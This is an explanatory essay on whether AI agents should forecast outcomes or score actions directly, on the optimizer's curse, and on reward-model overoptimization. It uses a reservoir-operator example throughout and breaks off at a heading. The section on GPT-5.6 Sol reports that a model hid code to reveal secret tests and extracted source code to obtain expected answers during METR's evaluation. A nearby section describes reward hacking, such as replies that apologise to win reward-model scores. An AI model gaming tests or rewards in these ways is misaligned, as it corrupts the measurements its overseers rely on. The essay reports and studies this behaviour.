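The reservoir operator forecasts only whether the valley will be fine, short of water or flooded. She leaves out the colour of the sky and the number of ducks on the water. An engineer building a forecasting system has to decide how much to leave out. The system could predict the next state of the world in full, or only the parts the evaluation function uses. It could also skip the forecast and score the actions directly, using either a rule of thumb or a large neural network trained on past results.

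### Objective mismatch

A complete forecast can serve any goal, so nobody has to decide in advance what matters. Developers usually train such a forecaster to predict the next observation as accurately as possible, counting every part of it equally. A forecaster without errors would be good enough for any decision, but real networks have limited capacity, so they become more accurate on some things by becoming less accurate on others. Training that counts everything equally doesn't favor the things that matter to the decision.

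Suppose the operator scores a flood at −100, so that the true value of releasing is 87 and that of holding is 80. She has two models that give the same forecast for releasing but make different errors about holding. The duck-blind model has the correct chance of a flood but puts 20% of the probability on the wrong number of ducks. It still scores holding at 80, so she would correctly release. The flood-blind model has the correct number of ducks but puts the chance of a flood at 5% instead of 10%. It misplaces only 5% of the probability, so by the usual measure its error is a quarter as large, but it scores holding at 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90, and she would wrongly hold.

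Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem objective mismatch in 2020. Developers train the forecaster to make its next prediction accurate, but they use it to make good decisions. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review the earlier work and report that prediction accuracy and decision quality are often uncorrelated. They also argue that the makers of video world models have run into the same problem. Many benchmarks for these models reward realistic video more than usefulness for decisions.

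### Value-aware models, value equivalence and MuZero

One response is to keep the forecaster but give more weight to the errors that affect decisions. Value-aware model learning, which researchers developed in the 2010s, measures an error by how far it shifts the average value of the next state:

Σ (P′ − P) × V, summed over all next states,

where P′ is the model's forecast, P the true one and V the value of each state. For holding the water, this is 0 for the duck-blind model and 10 points for the flood-blind one. A network trained to reduce it would spend its capacity on floods.

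This requires knowing V, which already includes a forecast of everything that follows. The system therefore needs V to train its forecaster, and needs the forecaster to work out V. It can alternate between training the forecaster and updating V, but if it undervalues something at first, the forecaster may learn to neglect that too.

The value-equivalence principle, which Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020, specifies how much a model may leave out. It starts from a set of policies and a set of value functions. Two models are equivalent for those sets if, in every state, they give the same one-step score,

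Σ π(a | s) × [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)],

for every policy π and value function V in them. The outer sum is over actions and the inner one over next states. A planner that uses only those policies and values can replace the true model with any equivalent one.

For example, the operator's forecast for releasing was 68% fine, 30% shortage and 2% flood. With her original scores of 100, 70 and 0, releasing is worth 89. It is also worth 89 with those scores under a much cruder forecast of 89% fine and 11% flood. If she then lowers the flood's score to −100, releasing is worth 87 under the original forecast but 78 under the crude one. Holding is worth 80, so she would wrongly hold if she used the crude forecast.

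She could have avoided this by requiring the model to be right for both sets of scores. Only the true forecast of 68%, 30% and 2% gives 89 with the first set and 87 with the second. In general, requiring it to be right for more value functions rules out more of the simpler substitutes, until only a full forecast of the outcomes remains.

MuZero, a program that DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, is the best-known system with a limited forecast. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games by planning with a model learned from its own play. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second predicts how the list will change after each possible move, and a third uses the list to estimate how good the position is and which moves look promising. MuZero uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

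In training, MuZero runs its model through moves it actually played. It then adjusts the networks so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted values match later results, and the predicted moves match those its search preferred. It is never trained to reproduce the board or the screen, so the list can omit anything that doesn't help with these predictions. But an engineer can't compare the list with the real position to find out whether a bad move came from a bad forecast or a bad evaluation.

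### A gridworld in which the researchers knew what mattered

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests how badly an ordinary accuracy score can mislead a developer, using a world small enough to solve exactly. A wall divides an eight-by-eight grid in two. An agent has to pick up a key, open the door in the wall and reach a goal on the other side within 60 steps. The best route takes 11 to 13 steps.

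Twelve numbers describe the state of this world. Six affect the task: the agent's position, the key's position, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions, namely a colour that stays fixed throughout an attempt, a switch that flips at every step, and the positions of two objects that move at random.

All the models used the same planner, which tries every sequence of up to four moves in the model and looks up the true value of the state each sequence leads to. It then makes the first move of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again. Since the values are exact, any difference in success between two models comes from their forecasts.

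The researchers measured the relevance of each number by changing it alone and recording how much the value of the state changed. They then defined decision-relevant prediction error as

the average over ten predicted steps of Σ wⱼ × (predicted value of number j − its true value)²,

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1 and are zero for the six distractions. Total error is the same formula with equal weights on all 12 numbers.

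The researchers tested 55 models. Seven were trained neural networks. The other 48 used the true rules of the grid with random noise added to their predictions, at eight levels for the relevant numbers and six for the distractions. This let them shift error between the relevant numbers and the distractions while keeping the total the same.

| Model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
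|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on the distractions | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on the relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The total errors of the last two models differ by less than 1%, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. Even the model without added noise has some error, because nobody can predict an object that moves at random.

Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that a model with less error always succeeded more often. For the 48 models with added noise, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98.

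Small errors in the relevant numbers did not lower the success rate, because the planner rounds each position to the nearest cell. The rate stayed at 97% with noise of 0.1 cells, then fell to 85% at 0.2 cells and 46% at 0.3 cells. The same noise lowered the success rate more when the planner looked further ahead.

This result follows partly from the design, because the planner never reads the distractions and noise in them could not have affected its choices. The correlation of −0.98 therefore mostly confirms that more noise in what the planner reads leads to more failures. But the experiment also shows that a developer who ranked these models by total error would have learned very little about which to use.

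### Finding out what matters

The seven trained networks were closer to what a developer would have, and neither error measure ranked them reliably. Both measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, meaning that networks with higher error tended to succeed more often, though seven networks are too few to conclude much. One network trained only on the six relevant numbers had the lowest decision-relevant error of all but succeeded only 4% of the time. When it predicted several steps ahead, it drifted into states unlike those in its training data. A network trained on the same data with equal weight on all 12 numbers succeeded 75% of the time.

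A small average error can also hide a large error in a rare event. The researchers trained a separate network on 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. Its average error was small for every number it predicted. But when the agent picked up the key, the network predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key". The correct value was 1, and the planner needed at least 0.5 to open the door. Every route to the goal therefore looked impossible, and the agent never succeeded. In the main comparison, the success rate was 79% with extra weight on key pickups and door openings and 75% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

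A developer also has to know which parts of the state matter. In the gridworld, a plain list of the six relevant numbers worked as well as the exact weights. But when the researchers tried to estimate relevance from data, their estimate put about 40% of the weight on the distractions, and the resulting measure was no better than total error. Even adding only the colour to the correct list weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. Someone who understands the task can often write such a list by hand, as the operator did with her three outcomes, but for someone who doesn't, working out what to forecast may be as hard as making the forecast.

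### When the goal changes

Wang and colleagues then changed the task and kept the world the same. The colour, previously a distraction, now showed which of two cells was the goal, and entering the other cell ended the attempt with a penalty. They compared a model with noise on the colour to one with similar noise on the switch, which was still irrelevant.

| Model | Total error | Success at the first task | Success at the new task |
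|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the colour | 0.310 | 97% | 82% |
| Noise on the switch | 0.333 | 97% | 97% |

The paper describes this as a reversal of the models' ranking, but the two had tied on the first task. The result still shows a risk of limited forecasts. Someone who built a model for the first task would have been right to ignore the colour and would have seen no problem until the goal changed, when the agent walked into the wrong cell in 35 of 240 attempts.

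A limited forecast can become unreliable when behaviour changes, as well as when the goal changes. A 2024 analysis cited by Wang and colleagues found that MuZero's model was accurate for the kinds of play it was trained on but generalised poorly to policies outside its training. A limited forecast is therefore safest when both the goal and the way of pursuing it will stay much the same.

### World Reward Models

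If a forecast will be fitted to one goal anyway, it may be simpler to leave it out. Lee and colleagues argue for this for software agents that write machine-learning programs. Such an agent writes several versions of a program, runs them and keeps the one with the best score. A run can take hours, so some agents ask a language model to reason about how two programs would perform, and run only the predicted winner.

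Lee and colleagues propose a World Reward Model, which takes a task and two programs and returns the probability that each program would win, without predicting what happens when they run. It learns from pairs of programs that have already been run, so its training labels are real results.

The argument rests on a theorem about evidence. Let η_k be the chance that program k would win, given everything known before any program runs. Suppose a system forecasts the runs and then selects program k with probability π_k. It picks the winner with probability

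Σ π_k × η_k ≤ the largest η_k.

For example, if program A has a 70% chance of winning given the code and the task, a system that picks A 80% of the time is right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. The best direct selector always picks A and is right 70% of the time.

More reasoning can't raise this limit. The system computes its forecast from the code and the task, perhaps with some random numbers, so the forecast adds no evidence about the real run. Likewise, a river model that uses only gauge readings gives the operator no evidence beyond those readings. Trying a program on a small part of the data would provide new evidence, but Lee and colleagues count that as running it. They prove the limit both for the chance of picking the winner and for expected reward.

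### How an accurate-looking forecast can pick the worse option

Forecasting can also make decisions worse. Lee and colleagues give an example in which each of two options produces 11 bits. The first bit is the reward and the other ten are irrelevant.

| | Chance that the reward is 1 | Chance that each irrelevant bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Option 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The forecaster can use only one probability for all 11 bits of an option. Developers train it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the probability that makes the recorded bits as likely as possible. With unlimited data, this is the average of the 11 chances:

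- Option 1: (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 0.16
- Option 2: (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 = 0.85

The system then reads the chance of a reward from these figures and picks option 2 every time, which gives a regret of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. More data would not help. If the developers had trained the same forecaster on the reward bit alone, it would have learned 0.8 and 0.3, and the system would have picked option 1. Even one irrelevant bit would cause the mistake, since the averages would then be 0.45 and 0.60.

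A forecaster with one probability for the reward and another for the remaining bits would choose correctly, so the error comes from combining a rigid model with training that counts every bit equally. Real forecasters are far more flexible, but the example resembles a program's log, which may contain thousands of lines about progress and only one reporting the final score.

### How well did the direct selector do?

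Lee and colleagues built a World Reward Model called ForeCritic by training a language model with nine billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of programs. They tested it on 12,438 other pairs from the same 26 tasks.

| Selector | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| ForeCritic | 79.4% |
| The same model before training on real results | 54.5% |
| General-purpose language-model judges | 53–62% |
| ForeCritic, when it had seen neither program in training | 71.5% |

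Many of the test pairs contained a program that ForeCritic had already seen in another pair, and it might have learned there whether the program was good. The 71.5% is therefore a better guide to its accuracy on new programs, although it comes from only 501 pairs and the tasks were still familiar. On 91 pairs that an agent had written for a separate set of ten tasks, ForeCritic was right 70.3% of the time and a general-purpose model 63.7%, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

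The researchers also used ForeCritic in three existing agents. The average time per task fell by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5. In two of the agents, which normally run every program, average scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals. In the third, which normally asks a language model to judge the programs, the score rose from 0.527 to 0.607. With a fast selector that was right on only 56% of pairs, all three agents scored lower than originally. The researchers ran each setup once on each of ten tasks, so the differences in score are only suggestive.

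These results show that training on real outcomes helps a great deal. They don't show that direct scoring is better than forecasting, because none of the general-purpose judges had been trained on the 5,000 results. The model that ForeCritic was trained from also scored programs directly, and it did worse than the best judge that reasoned about the runs. A fairer test would train a forecaster on logs from the same runs and compare it with ForeCritic.

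### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares ideal selectors, and an ideal forecaster reaches the same ceiling as an ideal direct scorer. Lee and colleagues also prove that each kind of system can reproduce the other's choices. The practical question is therefore which comes closer to the ceiling with limited data and computing power. Chess players, for example, look ahead because they can't see the best move at a glance, even though the position on the board already contains all the evidence about it and looking ahead adds none.

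Direct scoring also needs a supply of real results. Anyone with enough computing time can run two programs on the same task and see which is better, but the operator can't both release and hold the water in the same storm. Floods are also rare, so she would wait a long time for useful labels. A river model can be trained on data from every wet day, even when no one had a decision to make. The theorem takes the evidence at the moment of choice as fixed, so it doesn't cover this difference in the data available for training each system beforehand.

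ForeCritic's training labels are also based on a single goal, the highest test score. If its users began to care about memory or running time, they would have to label the pairs again. With a forecaster that already predicted test score, memory and running time, they would only need to change how much weight each one gets.

Even with a fixed goal, the likely winner may be the wrong choice. In another example from the paper, one program always scores 0.6, while its rival has a 51% chance of scoring 0.61 and otherwise scores 0. A selector trained on winners would pick the rival because it is more likely to win, even though its expected score is only 0.31. Lee and colleagues allow for World Reward Models that estimate the expected score instead, but they did not train one.

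### Do forecasts help agents act?

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, tested forecasts in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it away. At each step a small language model proposed four actions. A world model predicted what the agent would observe after each one, and a critic, a network trained to estimate the chance of eventual success, evaluated the predicted situations. The researchers compared several ways of choosing among the four proposals:

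| How the agent chose | Success |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9% |
| Critic's value of the situation predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic's value of the situation predicted by a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's value of the real next situation | 70.4% |

The agent gained 9.5 points with the trained world model, compared with 13.5 when it saw the real results. Some of that gain may have come from extra experience, because the model's training data for this test included trials of actions that the agent had proposed but not chosen. The model predicted 99.7% of observations exactly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when they revealed new objects. This fits the theorem's point about evidence, since a forecaster can't work out what is in a closed cupboard.

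Gao and colleagues then used the forecasts to train the agent. When the world model and critic ranked one proposed action above the others, training made the agent more likely to choose it. Kinds of comparison that had recently matched real results were given more weight. In ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% when trained with PPO, a standard method. In ScienceWorld, a similar simulation of school science experiments, the success rate was 52.9%, compared with 39.3% for PPO. The method beat the best refinements of PPO that they tested by 6.5 percentage points in ScienceWorld but had no advantage over them in ALFWorld.

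The finished agent chooses actions directly, without the world model, having learned partly from forecasts of actions it never took. This method can train a direct scorer when trying every action would be impractical, so a developer who wants a fast final system may still benefit from building a forecaster first.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, found much less benefit in a different use of prediction. They examined methods that train the agent itself to predict its next observation, in the hope that it will then act better. In addition to training on the correct observations, they trained some agents on real observations taken from unrelated moments, and others with rewards decided by a coin flip. These are the results in ALFWorld when the agent could see a list of permitted actions:

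| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Correct observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on the correct observations more than tripled the single-attempt success rate, but most of the gain remained when the observations were wrong or the rewards were random. The gain alone is therefore not strong evidence for world models. Across three comparisons, spanning two simulations and two training methods, wrong observations reduced prediction accuracy by 15 to 62 percentage points but reduced the single-attempt success rate by at most 2.75 points. When the ALFWorld agent had to write its own actions without a list, training on correct observations led to a success rate of 9%, while wrong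 observations and random rewards each led to about 14%.

The extra training seems to have changed the agents' habits instead. They considered more alternatives before acting and repeated themselves less. With the list, the share of steps spent in repeated cycles fell from 25% to between 2% and 3% after each of the three kinds of training.

Che and colleagues' agents practised prediction but did not have to forecast and evaluate the result of each option before choosing. In Gao and colleagues' ALFWorld test, the critic evaluated each forecast, which may explain why prediction helped more there, although the studies differ in their models and training methods. Che and colleagues also cite a study of Rubik's cubes in which networks that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later training, so accurate prediction may help more in some tasks than in others.

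Agents that do consult a forecast can still do worse if the forecast is too detailed. Lee and colleagues cite work on a web-browsing agent that succeeded less often when it predicted its entire next observation than when it made no prediction.

In robotics, few benchmarks directly compare policies that use a world model with policies that go straight from observation to action. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots, simulated agents and world models, and only 11 explicitly make this comparison. Of the 160, 113 measure success at tasks, 43 score predictions without acting on them, and four turn predictions into actions and score the results. The survey concludes that researchers can't yet say whether world models make robots better at their tasks, or at which ones. To find out, researchers would have to run both kinds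 of policy on the same tasks and report the difference for each ability, such as coping with hidden objects or planning many steps ahead.

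## Why does the chosen action tend to be worse than its score?

Suppose the reservoir operator can set her gates in ten ways, all of which are really worth 88 points. Her score for each setting is right on average, but any one score is off by about 5 points at random. If she picks the setting with the highest score, that score will be about 96 on average, but she will get 88. Since the settings are equally good, the one she picks is the one whose score was raised most by random error.

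Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They take an action's true value to be the expected utility that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. A firm normally runs a more limited analysis, such as a $50,000 study when a full one would cost millions, and then takes the option with the highest estimated value.

### Three actions worth nothing

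Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three actions whose true values are all 0. The estimate of each is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the three errors are independent. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who takes it at face value expects to gain 0.85 and gains nothing. With more actions, there are more chances of a large error in some action's favour:

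| Number of actions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average disappointment | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 |

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that when estimates are unbiased, the action with the highest estimate is on average worth no more than its estimate, whatever the true values are. The chosen action's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best action, and its true value is at most that of the best action. The chosen action's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best action, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

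Independent errors matter because they give each action its own chance of being overestimated. Suppose two equally good actions each get an estimate that is either too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the decision-maker will then pick an action with such an estimate. If both estimates always share the same error, the chance is 50% and the curse disappears. Plans for developing an oil field, for example, may share an error because they all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there. In the three-action example, a correlation of 0.75 between the errors would halve the average disappointment, to about 0.42.

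The curse also weakens when the actions really differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced their figures for three actions worth −Δ, 0 and Δ after a reader found an error:

| Δ | Disappointment as first published | Corrected | Chance of choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
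| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The first published figures match the winning estimate minus the true value of the best action. The correct calculation subtracts the true value of the chosen action instead. The figures therefore leave out the regret from choosing wrongly, which averages 0.32 when Δ is 1.

Choosing the highest estimate may still be the right decision. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is in the overoptimistic estimate, not the choice. If the operator's ten scores are equally reliable, she has no better way to choose among the settings. But an overoptimistic score may lead her to act when she should do nothing, for instance by paying for a project that costs more than it is worth.

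### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the decision-maker expected beforehand. Suppose the true values of actions like these are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the noise in the estimates has standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the decision-maker should read an estimate x as

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (x − m).

If m is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the fraction is ½, so she should adjust an estimate of 2 down to 1. A project that costs 1.5 then no longer looks worthwhile. The adjusted figures are free of the curse because 1 is the average true value of all actions with an estimate of 2, whether or not they are chosen.

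Statisticians call the distribution assumed in advance the prior, and the remedy depends on getting it right. If the decision-maker set the prior's standard deviation, τ, at 3 when it was really 1, she would adjust the estimate of 2 only to 1.8, and most of the disappointment would remain. If she set it at 0.5, she would adjust the estimate to 0.4 and turn down good projects. Even a τ of 1 is wrong for the three actions that are all worth 0, because it would reduce the average winning estimate only from 0.85 to 0.42.

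Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker may have no source for the prior. The hierarchical models used by Gelman and by Smith and Winkler can estimate the prior from many similar cases. For example, if the estimates for a hundred comparable projects have a variance of 2, and noise accounts for 1 of that, the true values must have a variance of about 1. For an unfamiliar action, there may be no comparable cases and no good measure of the noise. The decision-maker then knows that the winning score is probably too high but not by how much, so she needs new evidence about that action before relying on its score.

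### Two kinds of error that a search can find

A search for the highest score can exploit errors in both the forecasts and the evaluation function. A program that compares a thousand gate schedules might pick one that the river model wrongly predicts will keep the valley dry. Or it might pick one that has exactly the effects the model predicts, but leaves the town with a full reservoir of foul water that the evaluation function counts as fine.

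The operator would notice the forecasting mistake when the valley flooded. After the evaluation mistake, the result would match the forecast, and the evaluation function would give it a high score again.

### A forecast that is accurate on average

A search can exploit even a forecaster with no random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves this with an example that could describe a reservoir gate. Suppose the benefit of opening the gate rises steadily from 0 to 100 until the gate is 99% open. Beyond that, the rush of water undermines the bank, and the benefit falls to 0 by the time the gate is fully open.

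An analyst has unlimited records of gate openings chosen at random, and fits a straight line that starts at 0 to predict the benefit of each opening. The line accounts for 96% of the variation in the benefit and is almost right for 99% of openings. But it predicts a benefit of 99.5 from opening the gate fully, so the planner does that and gets 0.

A common safeguard is to choose the action with a model fitted to half of the records and evaluate it with a model fitted to the other half. This works when the errors are random, because the second half has different errors. Here both halves produce the same line, so the second model gives the action the same inflated score.

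A more flexible model could fit the drop. But such models usually need regularisation, which pulls their estimates towards zero where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues prove that regularisation can also create false gains, even if the model can represent the truth and the analyst splits the data.

They then simulated a real use of such models, assigning refugees to American cities so that more of them find work. In the simulation, each refugee's chance of a job was the average of a number for the refugee and a number for the location, so with every location full, no reassignment could change the expected employment rate. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign another 1,000 to 43 locations. A model of the type used in an influential 2018 study falsely predicted a gain of around 60%, and two other types falsely predicted smaller gains. Published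 studies of real refugees had predicted gains of 22% to 75%.

The simulation shows that this evaluation method can produce a large estimated gain where none exists, but it doesn't show that the gains estimated from real data were false. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues re-examined the American results in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains* (2026), using methods that check or correct the model's predictions against actual employment outcomes. Their estimates were similar in size to the original ones and statistically significant in most cases.

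Other published gains may not have been checked this way. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that estimated a model from data, used it to choose a policy and reported an improvement. In 53 of them, the evidence for the improvement came from a model of the same type as the one used to choose the policy, and in 35 it came from that same model.

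### Reward-model overoptimization

Search can exploit the evaluation in the same way. Chatbot developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of replies, then train the chatbot to produce replies the reward model scores highly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Training on those scores encourages a chatbot to apologise whether or not it has done anything wrong.

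Leo Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. They could not ask people to judge every reply, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised a chatbot's replies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. They measured the amount of optimisation by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for the original chatbot and grows as the chatbot's distribution of replies moves away from the original. The gold score at first rose roughly in proportion to √K but fell beyond a certain point, an effect researchers call overoptimization.

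*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the problem to a change in the replies that the reward model scores. The reward model is trained on replies from the original chatbot, but the chatbot's replies become less like those as its own training continues. Even unlimited examples from the original chatbot may therefore not lead to the best policy. Repeatedly correcting the reward model for the current chatbot's replies, without collecting new judgements, led to a higher final reward than standard training, which stopped improving early.

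Newer training methods have not removed the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports it across model sizes, in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, and in systems that pick the highest-scoring of several replies. It can begin during the first pass through the training data. Good results on a fixed test do not rule it out, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites several evaluations that distinguish a reward model's accuracy from the performance of the policy trained on it.

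Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified setting in which the true values of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution. The average gain over the original policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

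where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4, so the gain can't exceed about 3.6σ. Raising K above 6.4 would not lift that ceiling, but would give the policy more room to exploit errors. Doubling the number of comparisons would lift it only to about 3.8σ.

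The optimizer's curse also grows roughly as the square root of a logarithm, because the highest of n independent normal draws is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean when n is large. Aouad and colleagues tested their rule using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with up to 4 billion. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results, but they haven't shown that it holds when people do the judging.

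### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Test scores for AI models have the same weakness. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

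| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. The model only needed to find answers that would pass the tests but that METR would reject, which it could do without altering the evaluator.

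### Shrinkage and pessimism

Pessimism is another remedy, which lowers the score of an action the less certain it is. It can recommend a different action from shrinkage. The table compares three actions, using a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the shrinkage and subtracting one standard deviation of noise for the pessimism:

| | Estimate | Standard deviation of the noise | After shrinkage | Pessimistic score |
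|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action B | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Action C | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Taking the estimates at face value leads to B, shrinkage leads to C, and pessimism leads to A. If the prior is sound, C has the highest expected value. Pessimism doesn't need a prior, but the decision-maker has to choose how much to subtract, and too large a penalty will rule out good actions that nobody has tried much.

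Ben-Haim suggests setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the action whose estimate is the most standard deviations above it. If the minimum is 0.5, C can fall short of its estimate by 2.3 standard deviations and still reach the minimum, A by 1.5 and B by only 0.8. If the minimum is 1.8, B is the best choice. This method also avoids a prior, but the choice depends on the minimum.

Machine learning developers often estimate uncertainty by training several models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much they disagree. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends ensembles as a practical defence against overoptimization. Ensembles work best when their models make different mistakes. A hundred analysts who each fitted a straight line to the gate records would all predict 99.5, and reward models trained on the same judgements might all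 overrate apologies.

### When uncertainty is the wrong warning

Disagreement between models can also be high in safe places. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested disagreement as a warning of danger for a simulated robot crossing a ten-metre arena with 12 obstacles, four of them moving. The planner compared 50 possible sequences of ten moves, and adding a penalty for disagreement between world models raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. The models disagreed where sensor readings were ambiguous or training data were sparse, and this was only weakly related to how close the robot was to an obstacle. The penalty steered the robot towards predictable places, which in narrow corridors were often near hazards.

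Other penalties worked much better with the same world model and planner:

| Penalty | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Disagreement between world models | 34% |
| High risk according to a network trained on past collisions | 14% |
| Short predicted time to a collision | 11% |
| Short predicted distance to the nearest obstacle | 1% |

The planner's basic score counted only the distance to the goal, so some of the improvement probably came from making the score favor avoiding obstacles at all. A penalty for uncertainty could not do this, because a collision can be easy to predict. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything and a small change in its path can cause a crash. Uncertainty penalties work better when the robot can see everything and its surroundings change smoothly.

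Wang recommends checking any warning signal against recorded outcomes before using it. In pairs of moments where only one was labelled as a collision, disagreement was higher for the collision 60% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. The network trained on past collisions ranked the pairs correctly 97% of the time.

### Checking the winner with fresh data

A new, unbiased measurement of the winning action removes the curse without a prior or a measure of uncertainty. In the example of the three worthless actions, a second, independent estimate of the winner would average 0. For the reservoir gate, the new evidence has to come from opening the gate fully, because fitting the same model to more records would repeat the mistake.

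When a full trial is impractical, analysts can sometimes use old records to check the new policy. If an agency placed refugees at random with known probabilities, analysts can look only at those who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and give more weight to the less likely placements. This avoids bias if the analysts did not use those refugees' outcomes to choose the policy. But with 43 equally common locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match, so the estimate would be very noisy. Analysts can reduce the noise by starting from a good model's predictions and using the real outcomes to correct them. This adds no bias even if the model turns out to be bad.

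Another response is to choose a policy that the available data can test. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, select policies partly for their chance of showing a statistically significant improvement in a later check. The policy most likely to pass that check stays close to past practice and makes a small improvement. Among the policies that best balance expected gain against the chance of confirming it, those with larger expected gains are less likely to be confirmed.

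To find errors in the evaluation, people need to judge outcomes afresh as well as collect new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits could pass the same hidden tests a second time, so someone has to examine how the model got its answers and decide whether they should count.

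## Can one step corrupt the other?

A reservoir operator who badly wants the valley to stay dry may come to believe that it will. Her forecast then depends on her evaluation function, so if she gives a flood a lower score, she may also judge it less likely. The two steps can also interfere with each other through the outside world. A machine may tamper with the instrument that measures its results, and an adviser may raise a client's hopes to earn a better rating.

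### Farmers and bakers

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) asked 145 Oxford students to study 12 charts and predict a later price of wheat, between £4,000 and £16,000. He randomly assigned them to play farmers, who earned more if the price turned out high, or bakers, who earned more if it was low. Both groups saw the same charts and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so a systematic difference between their predictions would have to come from what they stood to gain.

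On average, farmers predicted a price £452 higher than bakers did, with a standard error of £123. That figure excludes 13 students who later admitted to giving predictions that differed from what they believed, and including them lowers it to £390. Cautious farmers had a reason to predict a lower price than they believed, because the accuracy bonus would then compensate them if the price fell, so the gap in belief may have been wider. The gap in predictions was £635 on the charts that students felt least sure about and £269 on the others.

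### Why believe something pleasant?

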